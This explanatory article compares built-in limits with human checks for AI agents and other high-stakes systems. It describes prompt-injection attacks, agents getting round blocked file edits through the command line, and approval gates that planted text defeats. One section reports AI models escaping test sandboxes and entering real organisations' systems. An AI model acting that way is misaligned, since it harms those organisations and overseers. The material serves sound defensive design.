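# Architectural Constraints and Procedural Oversight for High-Stakes Automated Systems

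## What separates a built-in limit from a human check

High-stakes automated systems are machines and programs whose mistakes can kill people, damage property or lose large sums of money before anyone can correct them. Autopilots, reactor protection systems, chemical-plant controllers and trading programs are long-standing examples. A recent example is the AI agent, an AI model connected to tools that turn its outputs into actions such as payments, file changes or commands.

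Operators keep high-stakes automated systems safe in two broad ways. An architectural constraint is a limit built into a system's design, so that a forbidden action cannot take effect whatever the operator or the software commands. For example, a lift can be designed so that it cannot move while its doors are open. Procedural oversight means people checking, approving, monitoring or reviewing a system's actions under rules their organisation expects them to follow. For AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists approval checkpoints, live monitoring, batch review, and oversight assisted by other AI systems as forms of procedural oversight. It also states that people cannot approve every action when an agent carries out long chains of actions.

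### Who decides, and whether the decision binds

The distinction between a built-in limit and a human check involves two separate questions. The first is whether a fixed rule, a trained classifier (a model that has learned from examples to sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable), or a person makes the decision. The second is whether the action can take effect without that decision.

A road sign and a speed governor show why the questions need separate answers. Both can set the same fixed limit, say 90 kilometres an hour. A driver can go faster than the sign allows, but the governor prevents this by cutting the engine's fuel at the set speed.

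An instruction in an AI agent's prompt can make an action less likely, but it cannot block it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose developer tells it never to email customer data without approval. The model can still send the email unless the agent's permission to send email is removed. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents, similarly separates a policy stating that certain data are off limits from the authorisation check that enforces it when the agent requests the data. Because filters on an agent's inputs and outputs may miss things, the framework recommends enforcing the most important prohibitions independently of the agent's own interpretation where feasible.

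Computer security has a stricter test for enforcement. A reference monitor is a component that checks every attempt to use a protected resource, and it must meet three criteria: programs cannot bypass it, they cannot alter it, and its designers can verify that it works. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied these criteria to AI agents that write software and found that rules written in the prompt meet none of them. Some checks written in code also fell short. In experiments on three widely used coding agents, access checks sat inside individual tools and restricted only those tools, so when the file-editing tool refused to write a file, the agent could still write it through the command line.

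Watching an action is also different from stopping it, since a system can log and assess everything an agent does without preventing any of it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses "mediation" for observing an action and evaluating it against policy, and "enforcement" for blocking, changing or reversing it.

Five common safeguards fall in different places on the two axes.

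| Safeguard | What makes the decision | Can the action take effect without that decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox (a sealed computing environment) | A fixed rule | No, provided the seal covers every route out |
| Speed governor | A fixed rule | No |
| AI classifier that can block commands | A trained model | Not for the agent; yes for a user who turns the classifier off |
| Manager's sign-off | A person | Only if the software does not wait for the signature |
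| Monthly audit | A person | Yes, the action is already complete |

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier in the company's coding agent that examines the agent's commands before they run and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. These blocks apply only to the agent, so a user who wants such an action anyway can leave the mode with a keystroke or run the command by hand. The classifier can also misjudge a command even when its decisions are enforced perfectly. In Anthropic's test, it stopped 89% of dangerous commands and let about one in nine through, while human testers stopped 13.6%.

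A manager's sign-off can be bypassed unless software enforces it. If a company's handbook requires approval but its payment system will release money without it, the sign-off is a written rule that people can ignore. If the payment system holds the money until the approval arrives, the sign-off works as an approval gate, a point at which an action waits until a person or an automated check allows it. The wait is an architectural constraint, and the judgement that ends it is procedural oversight.

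A company cannot tell from the label on a gate whether it has bought a built-in limit or a human check. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, five of which offered a gate that pauses before an action. In all five, the pause froze only the branch of work that contained the gate. Another action launched in the same step could go ahead while the person was still deciding, so a later refusal could not stop it. When live models drove the unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural benchmark tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the flaw did not appear, but text planted by an attacker could reliably trigger it. The flaw lay in how the frameworks schedule work, so Khan's tests could expose it without an AI model. Anyone can check for it by triggering an approval request, withholding approval, and seeing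 whether another action from the same step runs anyway.

### Control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) instead distinguishes control from oversight mainly by when each acts. It reviews how management scholars, engineers and regulators use the two words and finds the usage muddled, sometimes even in laws that require "human oversight". It proposes that control should mean operational measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent failure. Oversight should mean work done after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, repair them, or give people reasons to avoid the next one. Oversight can prevent failure only if it has some control to act through, just as an alarm is useful only if the engineer it alerts has a switch.

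Under this scheme, sandboxes and rule-based limits are technical control, and a monthly audit is oversight. A manager who approves each payment before it is sent is exercising human control, but counts as procedural oversight under the definitions above. Because the two sets of terms divide the cases differently, readers need to keep track of which is in use.

Manheim and Homewood also disagree with Kaptein and colleagues about prompts. Manheim and Homewood treat a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, as a form of control because it is in place before the model produces anything. They see a user who removes it as circumventing a control, which is different from never having had one. Kaptein and colleagues say that prompting cannot enforce anything. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second is more useful for judging how a system behaves once it has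 started to go wrong, because a prompt works only as long as the model follows it.

Manheim and Homewood acknowledge that their distinction between control and oversight depends on how someone defines the system. Their example is an automated production line with a human inspector at the end who rejects faulty goods. The inspector is part of the system's control if the line and the inspector are defined as one system, but oversees the machine from outside if they are defined as two, even though the factory is the same in both cases. Manheim and Homewood therefore ask organisations to document, for each safeguard, which risk it addresses, when it acts, what it assumes and how it can fail.

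The analysis also explains why these systems still include people. A limit can work without human judgement only if someone has specified in advance what the system may and may not do. Engineers can do this for a fuel-injection pump, which runs too fast for a person to supervise anyway. It is much harder when a system's context changes or its range of actions has no clear boundary, so a person makes the judgements that were not specified in advance.

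Accountants have long classified safeguards in two ways. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) rulebook for federal agencies, classifies them as automated, manual or something in between, and as either preventive or detective. Supervisory approval before a payment is preventive. A review of past payments that recovers money sent in error is detective, and its value depends on how quickly someone acts on what it finds. GAO tells managers to consider preventive measures first. It also states that automated safeguards tend to be more reliable because they are less open to human error.

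### The hierarchy of controls

That last claim has a long history in workplace safety, where it takes the form of a ranking. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, has five levels, from most to least effective:

1. Elimination removes the hazard, for example by no longer using a toxic chemical.
2. Substitution replaces it with something safer, such as plant-based printing inks in place of solvent-based ones.
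3. Engineering controls keep the hazard away from workers with barriers, ventilation or changes to equipment.
4. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, job rotation, rest breaks and restricted access.
5. Personal protective equipment covers gloves, hard hats, respirators and the like.

The top three controls rank above administrative controls and protective equipment because they work "without significant human interaction", while the other two need continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. *Rethinking the Hierarchy of Controls*, an article in the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety, explains that a procedure depends on diligence, supervision and nobody being tired or distracted, and that workers may find a way around it if it slows production. CDC's description of the best engineering controls would be familiar to a security engineer: they come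 with the original equipment, users cannot modify or interfere with them, they require little from the user, and they do not get in the way of the work.

Architectural constraints correspond roughly to engineering controls, and procedural oversight to administrative ones, but the safety field itself is unsure where the boundary lies. Occupational Health & Safety classes lockout/tagout, the practice of locking a machine's power off before anyone reaches inside, as an administrative control. *What is a safety 'control'?*, a 2026 systematic review by Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell, lists lockout systems among the measures that remove exposure completely. The two-axis view explains the confusion, since a person has to decide to fit the lock, but once fitted, the lock keeps the power off.

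More seriously, Raheemy and colleagues found no agreed definition of a safety control in the literature they examined, and they judge that the hierarchy rests more on professional consensus than on measurement. Their main evidence is a 2020 study in which Barnett found 21 versions of the hierarchy across 66 publications dating back to 1952. Barnett concluded that the rankings came from consensus or speculation, without research to justify their order. On this view, the ranking is an often-repeated argument about human dependence rather than a research finding. Even current standards disagree on the number of levels, since one American standard inserts warnings as a sixth.

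*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) pooled 100 studies covering 120 interventions. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, and they were most effective when they did not depend on a "decision-to-use" by the worker. Coaching, feedback and safety training were less effective, and training achieved little on its own. The reviewers concluded that the results agree with the hierarchy of controls.

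This answers part of the objection, but only about a third of the studies were of high quality, and the search for them ended in July 2015. The evidence on administrative controls, and on audits and certification, was too thin for firm conclusions. The data therefore favour engineering controls over attempts to change individual behaviour, but the case for ranking engineering controls above administrative ones still rests largely on reasoning. That reasoning is good, but it comes from settings where the hazard is a blade or a fall. An AI agent differs from these hazards because it may respond to a refusal by trying another route to the same result.

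The finding about the decision to use a safeguard applies more easily to automated systems, because it concerns people rather than the hazard. One can ask of any safeguard on such a system whether it works only if someone chooses to use it each time.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, matches them to orders and sends payment instructions to the company's bank. It can make up to 10 payments a minute, averaging $2,000 each, so at full speed it moves $1.2 million an hour. It might start paying false invoices because a fraudster hid instructions in an attachment, someone corrupted the supplier records, or the model misread what it received. The company would then keep losing money until something stopped the payments.

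Each of the five safeguards has a counterpart here. A sandbox would let the agent reach only the bank's payment function. A rate limit, the equivalent of a speed governor, would cap the number or total value of payments in a given time. A classifier could score each payment and hold the suspicious ones. A manager who had to sign every payment would have six seconds for each if the agent ran at full speed. With a monthly audit, the agent could make 96,000 payments worth $192 million over 20 eight-hour working days before the auditor looked at any of them.

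In reliability engineering, a safe state is a condition in which a system can be left without causing harm. The invoice agent can easily reach one by pausing all payments, so that suppliers wait and no money leaves. An airliner in flight has no such easy option, because shutting down its engines is itself dangerous.

A trip is an automatic halt or shutdown that begins when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. For example, the company's bank connection might freeze the agent once payments to new suppliers pass $50,000 in an hour. A trip is spurious if there was no danger, as when genuine invoices from newly hired contractors push the total over $50,000.

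The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a safeguard does not work when the system needs it. If the freeze fails one in every 100 times that false payments cross the threshold, the probability is 0.01. A common-cause failure is one fault or event that disables several safeguards at once. If the automatic freeze and the human reviewer both rely on the same supplier register, a forged entry that marks a fraudster as an established supplier gets past both. Multiplying their separate failure rates would therefore greatly understate the company's risk.

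## Limiting which actions are possible

Designers can prevent some harmful actions by making a system unable to perform them. A bounded action space is a fixed set of actions, targets and values that the system cannot go beyond. A lift controller has a small one, since it can only move the car, stop it and work the doors. An AI agent with a command line can write and run new programs, so it starts with almost no bounds and its designers have to add limits from outside.

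### One payment, step by step

Suppose the invoice agent has read a bill for printer paper and proposes to pay it. The model itself produces only text: a request to call the payment tool with a supplier's name, an account number, an amount and an invoice number. The request goes to an enforcement point, a program outside the model that stands between the agent and its tools. The program handles it in four steps:

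1. It checks the tool. This agent may call the payment function, but not the functions that add suppliers or change their bank details.
2. It checks the target. The account number must match the one in the company's supplier register.
3. It checks the other arguments. The amount must agree with the purchase order and fall under a ceiling, and the invoice must still be unpaid.
4. If every check succeeds, it calls the bank with a credential that permits payments to registered accounts and nothing else. If any check fails, it refuses the request and logs it.

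The agent never holds the bank credential, so a model under a fraudster's control cannot skip the checks by calling the bank itself. The narrow credential also limits the damage from a bug in the enforcement point, because the bank will still reject a payment to an unregistered account. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means each part of a system gets only the permissions its job requires.

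*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a general version of this arrangement. The design splits an agent into two processes on the user's computer. One runs the model and has no tools, no file access and no outside connection except to the model's provider. It can only send proposals to the other process, which holds the tools and checks each proposal in up to four stages, in order: fixed rules, a list of 37 dangerous patterns alongside a trained classifier, a second language model, and the user. The second model sees only the proposed action and its contents, so a misleading conversation cannot influence it. An error at any stage blocks the action.

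Fokou tested the checks by feeding them 280 harmful actions directly, as if an attacker had taken complete control of the model. The default settings blocked 277 of them and allowed all 50 legitimate actions in a separate set. The strictest settings blocked all 280, but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. Fokou had added rules and patterns after earlier tests exposed gaps, so Parallax may do worse against attacks it hasn't been tested on. Fokou also tested only single actions, so the results don't show how many whole tasks an agent could finish under these checks.

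In Parallax, fixed rules settled only 43 of the 280 attacks. The patterns and classifier settled 163, the second model settled 73, and a simulated user settled one. Most decisions therefore came from pattern matching or a trained model, either of which can be wrong. Parallax also checks the command that starts a script but not the script itself, so harmful code that the agent has written can get through.

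### Allowlists

A policy can list what it forbids (a denylist) or what it permits (an allowlist). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 52 of them, a command filter contributed to the problem because it checked a command's wording and ignored its effect. A program can delete a file in many ways, and a denylist has to anticipate all of them. An allowlist doesn't have to, but it blocks any legitimate action its author did not foresee.

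*The Same Zero* (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office tasks while some of the material they read contains an attacker's instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. The test used AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 576 runs for each defence.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 86.6% |
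| Stronger instructions in the prompt | 1.9% | 87.7% |
| A check on each call's arguments | 0.5% | 79.7% |
| A filter on which tools the agent can use | 0.0% | 25.0% |

The tool filter stopped every attack, but the agent then finished only a quarter of its work. With the argument check, the agent finished far more. Because the undefended agent already resisted most of these attacks, the two defenses differed in attacks stopped by only three runs out of 576.

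All three attacks that got past the argument check changed the user's password. *The Same Zero* also found a gap in how the check identified recipients. The check looked for singular field names such as "recipient", but the benchmark's email tool uses "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so it did not examine those fields. A safer policy would refuse any argument for which it has no rule, because tool definitions change and a refusal is easier to notice than an unchecked field.

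What each permitted action can do matters as much as the number of actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two sets of actions can look equally expressive but differ greatly in how much damage they allow. A mouse click is a small action, but clicking "confirm" can delete an account. The paper also distinguishes the action a model selects from the permission the system uses to carry it out. The invoice agent's payment tool would look the same to the model whether it used a narrow credential or an administrator's login, but a fraudster could do far more with the administrator's login.

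### Separating the plan from untrusted data

An attacker who cannot give an agent new tools may still be able to redirect the ones it has. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) addresses this by separating planning from reading. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe it, one model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan in advance as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and returns values such as names or dates. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. For the invoice agent, a plan might look like this:

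```
bill    = open_attachment("8812.pdf")
account = extract(bill, "account number")
pay("Northgate Paper", account, 1850)
```

An instruction hidden in the attachment cannot add a line to this plan, because the planning model never receives the attachment. The instruction can still change the value of `account`, so CaMeL records where each value came from and who may read it. A policy checks these records before each tool call. A policy for payments could reject any account number that came from an attachment, so the plan would have to take the number from the supplier register.

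This separation limits the agent whenever a legitimate task depends on the contents of the untrusted material. If a user tells the agent to do whatever Anna asks in her email, the planning model has to write the plan without seeing the email.

Published figures conflict on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt-injection attacks on AgentDojo and kept comparable task performance. Later re-runs found a much larger loss. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the SecureClaw system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies switched on.

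Both re-runs come from teams with a competing design, and the SecureClaw team ran CaMeL's code through adapters, which may have made it fail some tasks. Still, *The LLMbda Calculus* gives good reason to think that the strict rules themselves cause much of the loss. It cites TypeGuard, a separate system that enforces similar rules. On one group of 21 AgentDojo tasks, TypeGuard completed 15 with its policies off and 8 with them on, while CaMeL completed 7. TypeGuard's developers noted that many of the tasks need data flows that no secure policy would allow. They suggested asking the user to confirm those flows, which would recover some of the lost tasks by bringing back a human check.

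CaMeL also uses more computation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied it to agents that operate a desktop, where the plan has to cover in advance whatever might appear on the screen. On 17 tasks, the models' output rose from 13,120 tokens (word fragments) to 456,105.

CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't naturally express a rule about the whole job, such as "every incident ticket must be resolved or escalated before the agent finishes". Nikolaou and colleagues add a stage that checks the complete plan before any of it runs. Their software translates the plan into a diagram of every state the program could reach, and a model checker exhaustively searches the diagram for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planning model receives that path as feedback and tries to repair the plan. The diagram treats each loop as if it could run any number of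 times, so the checker may reject some safe plans.

### Sandboxes and held actions

A sandbox is meant to catch what checks on individual tools miss, because it covers everything the agent runs, including programs the agent has written itself. The difficulty is deciding what the sandbox should block. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox did not fit the work. Some sandboxes blocked software tests and builds that needed outside files, while others let the agent delete project files or leak passwords stored inside the sandbox. Of six widely used coding agents, three left the sandbox off by default, two offered to rerun a failed command without it, and one had no sandbox. As a result, users who tire of the prompts often end up widening the agent's permissions.

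A sandbox also cannot distinguish legitimate from harmful uses of a channel it permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent whose sandbox allows outgoing email. An attacker's instructions can still make the agent send confidential data in a plausible message.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) places an enforcement point at the sandbox boundary, where a tool call and a script the agent wrote itself both appear as the same file changes and network requests. Its monitor can release, refuse or hold an action. Suppose a coding agent follows an online setup guide and installs a small script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its work. Nothing about the installation reveals whether the script is routine or malicious. KAIROS makes the change in a copy of the files that only the agent can see, and lets the agent continue. If the script later tries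 to send out the user's private key, a fixed policy refuses the request, and a reviewing model with a record of the attempt discards the script.

On AgentDojo, KAIROS cut the success rate of attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of its ordinary tasks, about the same as the 82.7% it completed with no defence. When the researchers set the monitor to refuse every doubtful action instead of holding it, attacks succeeded about as often, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks. Most of the tasks lost under the strict policy in this test were therefore lost because the monitor had to decide too early. The monitor can hold only some actions, because it has to decide at once when the agent needs the reply to a request before it can continue.

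Hempel and colleagues claim to guarantee that no action takes effect outside until the monitor releases it, even if the agent is fully hostile. This holds only if the agent has no other way out, the monitor and its host computer are sound, and the model's provider does not help the attacker. The guarantee does not cover whether the monitor releases only the right actions, which depends on the policy and the reviewing model.

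Zhong and colleagues applied the same idea only to files. Their file system keeps an agent's changes provisional until the user accepts them. Agents completed 99% of 112 routine tasks with it, the same share as without it. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. Neither system can take back a secret once it has left the computer.

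### Limits that depend on the situation

A fixed list of permitted actions does not suit a vehicle, because accelerating is safe on an empty road but dangerous behind a stopped lorry. A shield is a program that works out which actions are safe in the system's current state and replaces any other action with a safe one before it takes effect.

To build a shield, an engineer needs a model of how each action changes the state, and a definition of which states count as failures. The calculation starts with every state that is not a failure. It removes any state from which no action is certain to keep the system within the set, and repeats this until nothing more drops out. From every state in the remaining set, S, at least one action is certain to lead to another state in S. The safe actions in a state s are then:

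A(s) = {a : every state that could follow s after action a is in S}

The shield allows any proposed action in A(s) and replaces any other with an action from A(s). If the system starts inside S and the model is right, a safe action is always available.

A braking vehicle shows how this works. At speed v, with brakes that slow it at a constant rate b, it stops in v²/(2b) metres. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 5 m/s², that is 40 metres. Suppose a stationary obstacle lies ahead and the controller chooses a new action every half second. For each possible action, the shield adds the distance the vehicle would cover in that half second to the distance it would then need to stop.

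| Action for the next half second | Distance covered | Speed afterwards | Distance needed to stop after that | Gap needed now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 10.25 m | 21 m/s | 44.1 m | 54.35 m |
| Hold speed | 10 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | 50 m |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 9.4 m | 17.5 m/s | 30.6 m | 40 m |

The shield removes "accelerate" once the gap falls below 54.35 metres and "hold speed" once it falls below 50, which leaves only braking.

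The Simplex architecture applies the same reasoning to whole controllers. A complex controller, such as a learned driving model, runs the vehicle most of the time, with a simple, verified controller as backup. A switch transfers control to the backup while it can still bring the vehicle to safety. In this example, the backup only brakes, and it takes over at a gap of 54.35 metres because the complex controller might accelerate during the next half second. Engineers have to verify only the switch and the simple controller, which is far easier than verifying a large neural network. However, the vehicle brakes earlier than it has to. At a gap of 52 metres, a shield would still let it hold its speed.

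Both guarantees depend on an accurate model of the world and accurate sensors. If a wet road halves the braking rate to 2.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 80 metres to stop, so if it starts braking at 40 metres it hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. If the road is dry but the sensor overstates the gap by five metres, the vehicle starts braking at 35 metres and hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. Engineers can allow for such errors by assuming the worst plausible road and sensor, but the vehicle must then keep a longer gap even on dry roads.

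Software agents can have limits of this kind too. Once the company has paid an invoice, the enforcement point can remove "pay this invoice" from the agent's options. But a shield can't use a formula like the one for braking distance to determine whether an invoice is genuine, so any model an engineer could use to compute safe actions would leave out much of the harm an office agent can do.

### Flight-envelope protection

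For more than three decades, airliners have had limits that depend on the aircraft's state. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Flight-envelope protection is software in those computers that keeps the aircraft within safe limits. For example, it can lower the nose when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, becomes so steep that the wing is about to stall.

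Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958–2025* (2026) credits this protection with a large gain in safety. It groups jets into four generations. Generation 4, which began with the Airbus A320 in 1988, has fly-by-wire controls, and its rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight is 91% lower than generation 3's. Generation 4 jets had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025. From 2016 to 2025, they had no fatal loss-of-control accidents, while generation 3 jets had about 0.06 per million flights.

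Airbus compiled these figures and has a commercial interest in them. Its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025, while generation 3 includes every Boeing 737 since the 1980s. The analysis excludes accidents that investigators have not yet classified, including the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787, a generation 4 jet, which killed 260 people. That crash followed a loss of engine thrust, though, and might not count as a loss of control. Generation 4's full record also includes Air France 447, an A330 that crashed in 2009 after losing reliable airspeed data and therefore much of its protection.

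The newer jets also differ from the older ones in ways unrelated to envelope protection. Generation 3 includes designs from the early 1980s, such as the MD-80, and Airbus attributes part of the fall in accident rates to regulation, training and safety culture. Its figures for another kind of accident allow a rough estimate of how much the protection itself contributed. Fatal accidents in which a jet leaves the runway are 60% rarer in generation 4 than in generation 3, even though only about 18% of the world's fleet has Airbus' system for preventing overruns. If general improvements also cut loss-of-control accidents by about 60%, they would leave 40% of the older rate. The actual figure is 9%, so the protection would have prevented about three-quarters of the remaining accidents. This estimate may be too low, because Airbus also credits fly-by-wire with some of the improvement on runways.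 A stronger test would compare A320s and 737s of the same age at similar airlines.

The same kind of software can also cause an accident. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when its flight control computers suddenly pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that at least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

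The A330 has three units that supply the angle of attack, and one of them had begun to send false spikes. The computers compared all three values and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed greatly from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well against a single spike, but not against several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The computers accepted a false reading and lowered the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

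The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. Airbus had not found the flaw through peer review, a safety assessment, simulation or testing when it developed the system in the early 1990s. It kept the protection and redesigned the calculation. A mistake in a built-in limit is present in every aircraft that runs the same software, but the manufacturer can correct it in all of them by distributing an update. If the protection accounts for even a modest share of the gain that Airbus reports, it has prevented far more harm than this flaw caused.

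### AI agents that reached outside systems

In 2026, the boundaries around AI agents failed in several tests of models' hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks and switched off the classifiers that guard its public products. The environment had no direct internet access, only a restricted service for installing software packages. OpenAI had set up this boundary as it intended, but the models defeated it by finding a previously unknown flaw in the service. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that OpenAI had described a separate case the day before, in which a model escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing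 site GitHub.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Agents that were supposed to work separately began sharing discoveries through the package service, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service in early July after an outage, but agents had regained internet access by 8 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models the company hosts.

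The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models entering the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left a connection open. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, and withdrew its first explanation, which was that the events were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. It now concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

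In a third case, a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so it did not breach any barrier. Preventing these actions would have required limits on what the model could do online.

Testers can find a misconfigured boundary by trying to cross it before the agent does. Fokou's Parallax runs such a test at every launch. The agent's process attempts several forbidden actions, such as opening an unauthorised network connection, and the system does not start if any of them succeeds. A similar test would probably have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's four cases. It would not have revealed a problem in OpenAI's case, because an ordinary attempt to reach the internet would have been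 blocked. OpenAI has since isolated its sandboxes more and further restricted internet access, so an agent has fewer services to search for unknown flaws.

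## Limiting how fast and how much

A system can do great harm through actions its designers meant to permit. If a fraudster gets a false supplier into the company's register and forges matching purchase orders, every false invoice passes the enforcement point's checks, and the agent can pay one every six seconds. A rate limit restricts how much the company can lose before someone discovers the fraud, even if nobody can tell which invoices are false.

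### The token bucket

The usual design comes from computer networking. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes a notional bucket that holds at most b tokens and gains new ones at a steady rate r. Each action uses up one token. When the bucket is empty, the software can delay the next action, drop it, or mark it and let it through. Marked actions still take effect, so a safeguard has to delay or drop any action that arrives when the bucket is empty.

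Suppose the invoice agent's bucket holds 10 tokens and gains one a minute. At its full speed of 10 payments a minute, the agent makes 11 payments in the first minute, which empties the bucket, and one a minute after that. In any period of length T, it can use the tokens already in the bucket, at most b, plus the rT tokens that arrive during the period. At most b + rT actions can therefore pass, however the agent times them. If c is the most that one action can lose, and T is the time it takes to detect a fault and stop it (including any delay before a stop command takes effect), then:

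loss ≤ c(b + rT)

A simpler counter that allows 60 payments an hour and resets on the hour has the same average rate but limits bursts less tightly. The agent could make 60 payments just before ten o'clock and 60 just after, for a total of 120 in about 12 minutes, while the bucket would allow 22 in that time.

### From payments to dollars

With no cap, a fault that goes unnoticed for 30 minutes lets through 300 payments, or $600,000 at the average of $2,000 each. The bucket cuts this to 40 payments, or $80,000.

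The $80,000 is only an estimate, because it uses the company's average normal payment of $2,000, and a fraudster can choose larger amounts. Forty false invoices for $50,000 each would cost $2 million. The formula gives an upper bound only when c is the largest payment the system allows, so the company also needs a cap on each payment. With a cap of $5,000, it can lose at most $200,000 in the 30 minutes.

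The company can tighten the limit by counting dollars as well as payments, just as network engineers often use one token per byte. A second bucket could hold up to $20,000 and refill at $2,000 a minute.

| Limits in force | Loss in 30 minutes at the average payment | Largest possible loss in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | $600,000 | The whole account balance |
| 10 payments, plus one a minute | $80,000 | The whole account balance |
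| The same, with a $5,000 cap per payment | $80,000 | $200,000 |
| The same, with a dollar bucket of $20,000, plus $2,000 a minute | $80,000 | $80,000 |

A dollar bucket alone would let through 20,000 payments of $1 at once, and someone would have to reverse them all. *General Characterization Parameters* (Shenker and Wroclawski, 1997), an internet standard, addresses the same problem in network traffic. It sets a minimum packet size, and the network counts any smaller packet as that size. If the company counted every payment as at least $100, a full dollar bucket would cover no more than 200 payments.

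These limits also slow legitimate work. At one payment a minute, the agent can pay at most 490 invoices in an eight-hour day, and a batch of 200 that arrives at once takes more than three hours to clear. If a company raises the rate r to handle its busiest morning, a fraudster can exploit the higher rate all year.

The formula also shows how quickly someone has to respond. If the company can tolerate a loss of $100,000 and caps each payment at $5,000, it can afford 20 false payments. A full bucket lets the agent make 10 of them at once, and the other 10 take 10 minutes, so someone has to detect the fault and stop the agent within that time.

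### What to count and for how long

No one is likely to respond within 10 minutes at night. Over 14 unattended hours, the payment bucket and the $5,000 cap would allow 850 payments and a loss of $4.25 million. Even the dollar bucket would allow a loss of $1.7 million. A rate limit does little to stop a fault that stays under the limit for a long time.

A cumulative limit solves this because it does not reset as time passes. The agent might pay out up to $100,000 in total, then stop until a person reviews the payments and resets the count. The loss between two reviews then cannot exceed $100,000, however large T becomes. The drawback is that work is interrupted more often. A company that pays 200 genuine invoices a day, worth $400,000 in total, would need four reviews a day.

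Engineers can combine limits over different periods. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* gives an example in which traffic has to satisfy two buckets, one that restricts short bursts and one that restricts the long-term average. If the invoice agent had a second bucket of 60 payments that gained 10 an hour, the first bucket would set the limit for the first hour and the second would set it after that. The maximum over an eight-hour day would fall from 490 payments to 140.

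The unit a limit counts matters as much as the period it covers. A single call to an email tool can reach one customer or 50,000, so a limit on calls does little to limit the harm. Here, a designer could instead limit reach, the number of people, accounts or machines the agent's actions affect. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be the number of files it can delete.

These rate limits do little against a single irreversible act. An agent with one token left can still delete the only copy of a database or send a confidential file to a stranger. A bucket has to allow at least one action or the agent cannot work. The only protection is therefore to make c small, by removing the action, limiting its size or holding it for approval.

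### Many agents under separate limits

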